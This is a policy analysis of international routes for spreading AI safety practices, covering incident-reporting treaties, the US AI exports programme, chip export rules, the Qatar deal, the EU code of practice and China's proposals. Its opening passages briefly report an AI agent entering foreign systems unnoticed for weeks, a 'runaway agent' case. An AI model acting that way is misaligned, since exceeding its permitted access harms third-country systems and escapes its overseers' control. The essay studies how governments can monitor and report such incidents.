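The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for the missing duty to report AI incidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, countries had negotiated a treaty that requires a government to notify others at once if an accident may send dangerous radiation across their borders. Governments notify each other directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and each names an office that can receive warnings at any time. The duty applies whether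 or not the country at risk bought anything from the one that had the accident.

Such a treaty would be harder to apply to AI. A government usually knows where its reactors are, but OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its own agent had done, and the American government could not have warned other countries about something it didn't know. An AI treaty would need national laws that make developers monitor their agents and report incidents to their own governments first. Governments would also have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report, since agents may probe foreign websites far more often than reactors leak.

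After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments have not said publicly which incidents they would report or how quickly. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, which is probably the most dangerous misunderstanding that an incident like Australia's could cause. But it connects only the two countries that make most of the leading models. If their agents entered a third country's systems, that country would still have to wait for someone to email it.

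## Safety conditions in export programmes and market-entry laws

Governments can use trade to spread safety practices without waiting for companies. An exporting country's government can attach conditions to the exports it licenses or promotes, and an importing country's government can bar products whose makers don't follow its rules. Market share helps the exporting government, because foreign customers will accept more conditions if they can't get an equally good product elsewhere.

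### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump's July 2025 order aims to spread American technologies, standards and governance models. It told the Department of Commerce to promote full-stack packages abroad, which combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The department invited proposals from April 1, 2026, under the terms in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had to form consortia, standing teams that could sell a complete system to a foreign ministry or business, but did not need a buyer yet.

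The US Commerce Department received 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On November 16 the department named the first 33 consortia. By then it called the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the Trump administration had begun to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents.

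Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. The business software company Salesforce leads another consortium. Its package runs AI agents on both Salesforce's and other companies' models, according to Stan's *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

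American trade officials will show foreign buyers the packages as a list to choose from. The consortia may also get faster export-licence reviews, introductions to foreign governments and referrals for federal financing, though none of this support guarantees a licence, a loan or a sale.

A second phase, for consortia that form around a particular foreign deal, opened for applications on November 30. These consortia need to supply only the layers the deal requires, so one selling only chips and servers could leave out the models and perhaps the security layer.

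### What a package must contain

The call requires five layers:

1. chips, servers, storage, cloud services and other infrastructure
2. systems for preparing and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

Most of the firm requirements concern nationality. The lead company must be American, and at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States. Americans must normally own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model can instead qualify if an American company adapts, secures and supports it. The department will not accept an open-weight model from a developer in a "country of concern", a group that includes China.

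In exceptional cases, a foreign company may supply the hardware or the models for a package meant for its own country. A package for South Korea could in principle use models from Naver, whose safety framework has no capability thresholds, and the call would not require Naver to add them.

The lead company must describe its privacy measures and how it will protect the software and AI systems. It must also name the American cybersecurity standards that these measures meet, "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". When the department chooses packages, it considers whether their security fits NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's catalogue of security controls or something comparable. It weighs this alongside national security, the aims of Trump's order and the programme's other requirements, without a fixed scoring formula.

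The call contains no request for model evaluation, AI incident reporting or a safety framework. A consortium could include all three in its security layer, and the department could consider them as "other risk-mitigation" measures. NIST's catalogue also has controls for reporting security incidents, such as a break-in at a data centre. But a consortium can meet every requirement without testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, or promising to tell a foreign government if an AI agent causes harm.

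Some packages will contain well-tested models anyway, and the programme may help sell more of them, but it does not make a careless consortium adopt better safety practices.

These terms may not even spread American technical standards, since a consortium can follow a comparable foreign framework instead. That flexibility makes commercial sense because a German hospital may need a cloud service that meets the country's C5 catalogue, and a package built only around NIST's controls would be hard to sell there.

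The officials in charge expect the programme to spread more than hardware and software. William Kimmitt, who runs the International Trade Administration, wants the world's AI infrastructure to use American "technology, standards, and values", as the agency put it when the programme opened. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, emphasised "trusted hardware" and "secure data" in remarks that CyberScoop reported. These descriptions fit the call's security requirements fairly well, but little in the call would spread American governance models.

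Critics doubt that the programme will change much. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The government cannot claim credit for such deals or for any safety practices that come with them.

Faster licences and access to financing are valuable, so the US government could ask for something in return. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested in 2025 that Washington seek commitments from the countries it helps, but the programme's call for proposals sets no safety conditions for foreign buyers. The best argument for leaving them out is that they would slow the programme and make cheap Chinese models more attractive, especially in countries where price matters most. But leaving them out puts sales ahead of safety practices and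 gives the government less reason to expect buyers to adopt them.

### Security rules for foreign data centres

The Department of Commerce has asked much more of foreign customers when it controls exports than when it promotes them. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Data-centre operators could get chips more easily if BIS approved them in advance as "validated end users".

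To keep that status, an operator would have had to meet many conditions set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest FedRAMP level, and nine further controls, and a FedRAMP-recognised assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

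Other conditions protected the parameters of the most advanced models, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Operators had to store the parameters on dedicated devices and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the parameters through a connection within six months, operators had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. They also had to report their stock of chips twice a year, vet staff and watch for insiders who might steal data.

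Most of these conditions were safety practices rather than technical standards. The rule also gave people in the host country some protection by requiring operators to make sure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

The rule had less on testing models. Operators had to follow a guide from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. The guide recommends testing how well a model resists attack, which is different from testing what harm the model could help a user cause. The conditions also did not stop a developer from publishing its model's parameters for anyone to download.

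How well these conditions would have worked is unknown. After protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some operators may have improved their security in preparation, but there seems to be no public evidence that they did.

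The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The new rule deals with a loophole in American law, which restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips in another country. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

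Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres that already rented out more than this had 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social networks.

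Operators, chip factories and exporters therefore have to investigate their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. These repeated checks also spread abroad through American control of the chip supply. But according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), their purpose is to stop restricted countries from getting around limits on chip sales. A data centre in Malaysia could become very good at checking who owns its customers without learning whether their models are safe.

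The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of smuggling is higher than normal. Chips going to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which favours American-owned data centres. Prakash and Potoski's work on foreign investment suggests that owners can carry a practice abroad when it is already common at home, so selling to these data centres might spread security practices further than selling to local companies would.

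### Chips for Qatar

Governments can also agree on conditions for a particular sale. On November 23, 2026, the United States promised to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-run data centres in Qatar.

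The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor whether operators comply. The U.S. Department of Commerce notes that earlier deals in the region had similar terms.

Qatar probably accepted these terms because it had no other good source of so many advanced chips. Huawei's attempts to export AI chips had mostly failed. Sellers who demand too much usually lose customers to competitors, but American dominance in chips gave the US government enough bargaining power to obtain changes in how a foreign data centre would operate.

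The conditions Washington announced keep the chips and computing power from people who should not have them. They could also protect models from theft, which would make everyone safer. Washington could also have asked for other practices, such as telling foreign governments when an AI agent running on these chips breaks into their systems. It would need to be careful how much it asked for, because each extra condition gives Qatar more reason to switch to Huawei if Huawei ever has enough chips to sell.

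The US government has also restricted access to models themselves, temporarily limiting exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026. Controls on a hosted model can target individual foreign customers, because the developer can open or close each customer's access within minutes. If a government delayed access until the developer had improved a safeguard, every foreign user admitted afterwards would benefit from the improvement. But those users would not learn from this how to test models or report incidents themselves.

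### The European code of practice

Europe has approached the problem as a buyer, by setting rules for AI sold in its market. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's planned AI law would have a "Brussels effect", in which some companies would change the products they sold outside Europe and some governments would copy the law. They thought product changes were particularly likely from large American companies with systems the law classed as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants.

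The EU later added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission published the voluntary Code of Practice for these models on July 10, 2025, and the rules began to apply that August.

The transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must have a safety framework and test for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally before release, and use outside evaluators unless certain exceptions apply. It must also report serious incidents.

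The code comes much closer to exporting a safety practice than anything in the American programme. It requires a company to decide in advance which risks it will accept and to give officials its reasons, though it does not require a particular test score.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were on the first list of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta still has to obey the law if it offers an advanced model in Europe, but it must show its compliance another way.

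### Whether Europe's rules changed products elsewhere

Testing is a good candidate for a Brussels effect because its cost depends little on the number of users. Suppose a developer spends $3 million testing a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe. Selling the same model in Kenya would not require paying for those tests again, so limiting the testing requirement to Europe would save the developer nothing. In this respect, Bradford's condition that products be hard to separate across markets holds very well.

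Developers can vary safeguards by market more easily than they can vary testing. If tests show that a model needs a filter, European law would not necessarily stop the developer from switching it off in other markets.

The leading American companies each have a single safety framework for their advanced models, rather than separate ones for Europe and the rest of the world. This is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the EU had a code, and the code includes much of the same method. Europe therefore turned an existing practice of American companies into a condition of doing business there.

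That could still matter a great deal, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when its competitors drop theirs. American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But California's law on safety frameworks took effect after the EU's rules did and before European fines began, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the EU's rules caused.

xAI offers a somewhat clearer case. It missed its own deadline for finishing its draft framework and released a fuller version in August 2025, within weeks of signing the safety chapter. European rules probably contributed, although xAI had also promised a framework at the Seoul summit.

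Meta fits the theory less well, because it refused to sign the code but has a safety framework. Mistral, which is based in Paris, signed the full code but had not published a framework when it came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a company's signature or its location in Europe were a good guide to what it does.

Mistral has some excuses. The index covered evidence only up to June, and the Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August. The code also lets companies send many details to the AI Office without publishing them. Mistral may therefore have been doing more than the reviewers could see, but no public evidence shows that its testing matched that of the leading American companies.

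Companies can also respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models' multimodal features, although Europeans could use products that included them. In Bradford's terms, a producer could escape this part of the rules by giving up some European business, at least for a model it gave away for free.

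The part of their prediction that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about is still untested, because the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws now apply from August 2028. A company selling hiring software in both Germany and Brazil therefore does not yet have to follow the rules that might have improved the Brazilian version.

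The delay left the rules for general-purpose models in place, so the EU's influence now depends more on the companies that build those models. This benefits other countries because thousands of products may be built on one developer's model. But a product built on a well-tested model can still be unsafe. For example, a company can use the model to rank job applicants without checking whether the rankings are fair.

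Other governments have borrowed some of Europe's ideas. South Korea's law has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk category, and in December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill that also sorts AI systems by risk. South Korea's law took effect before most of Europe's high-risk rules, but its fines are on hold, so companies there may not have to change what they do for some time.

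### China's offer to other countries

On July 26, 2025, three days after Trump signed the order on AI exports, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, which China suggested as the headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that autumn at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

The main attraction for poorer countries is access to technology. At the same conference, China published an action plan that promised cooperation on computing infrastructure, open-source AI and training for people in developing countries. A government that cannot afford American models, or worries that Washington might cut off its chip supply, has good reason to consider China's offer.

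The action plan also has a safety section, which calls for countries to assess risks promptly, build systems for testing AI, and share information about threats and emergencies. It supports managing AI according to risk category. These provisions are broader than the American export programme's conditions for its consortia, and they include evaluation and something close to incident reporting.

But the plan only states intentions. It sets no threshold at which a developer must stop, no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalty for hiding one. China's technical guidance is more detailed. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses the loss of human control, help with weapons and the misuse of open models. The framework is voluntary for companies, and countries that accept Chinese training or equipment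 do not have to adopt it.

China's binding rules mostly do not apply abroad. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude companies that develop such AI without offering it to people there. A Chinese developer that offered a chatbot only in Kenya would therefore not have to meet them. The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 would restrict some hacking technology but would not require foreign customers to test their models.

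The new organisation could still help spread safety practices through meetings between officials and scientists, as the international network of AI safety institutes has done. Wong and Fedasiuk see such bodies mainly as a way for Beijing to spread its own rules, including censorship. Members could take part in joint testing and ignore the rest, without first having to buy Chinese models. The plan's proposal to share threat information would be especially useful to a country in Australia's position if members agreed on who had to send a warning, who would receive it and how quickly.
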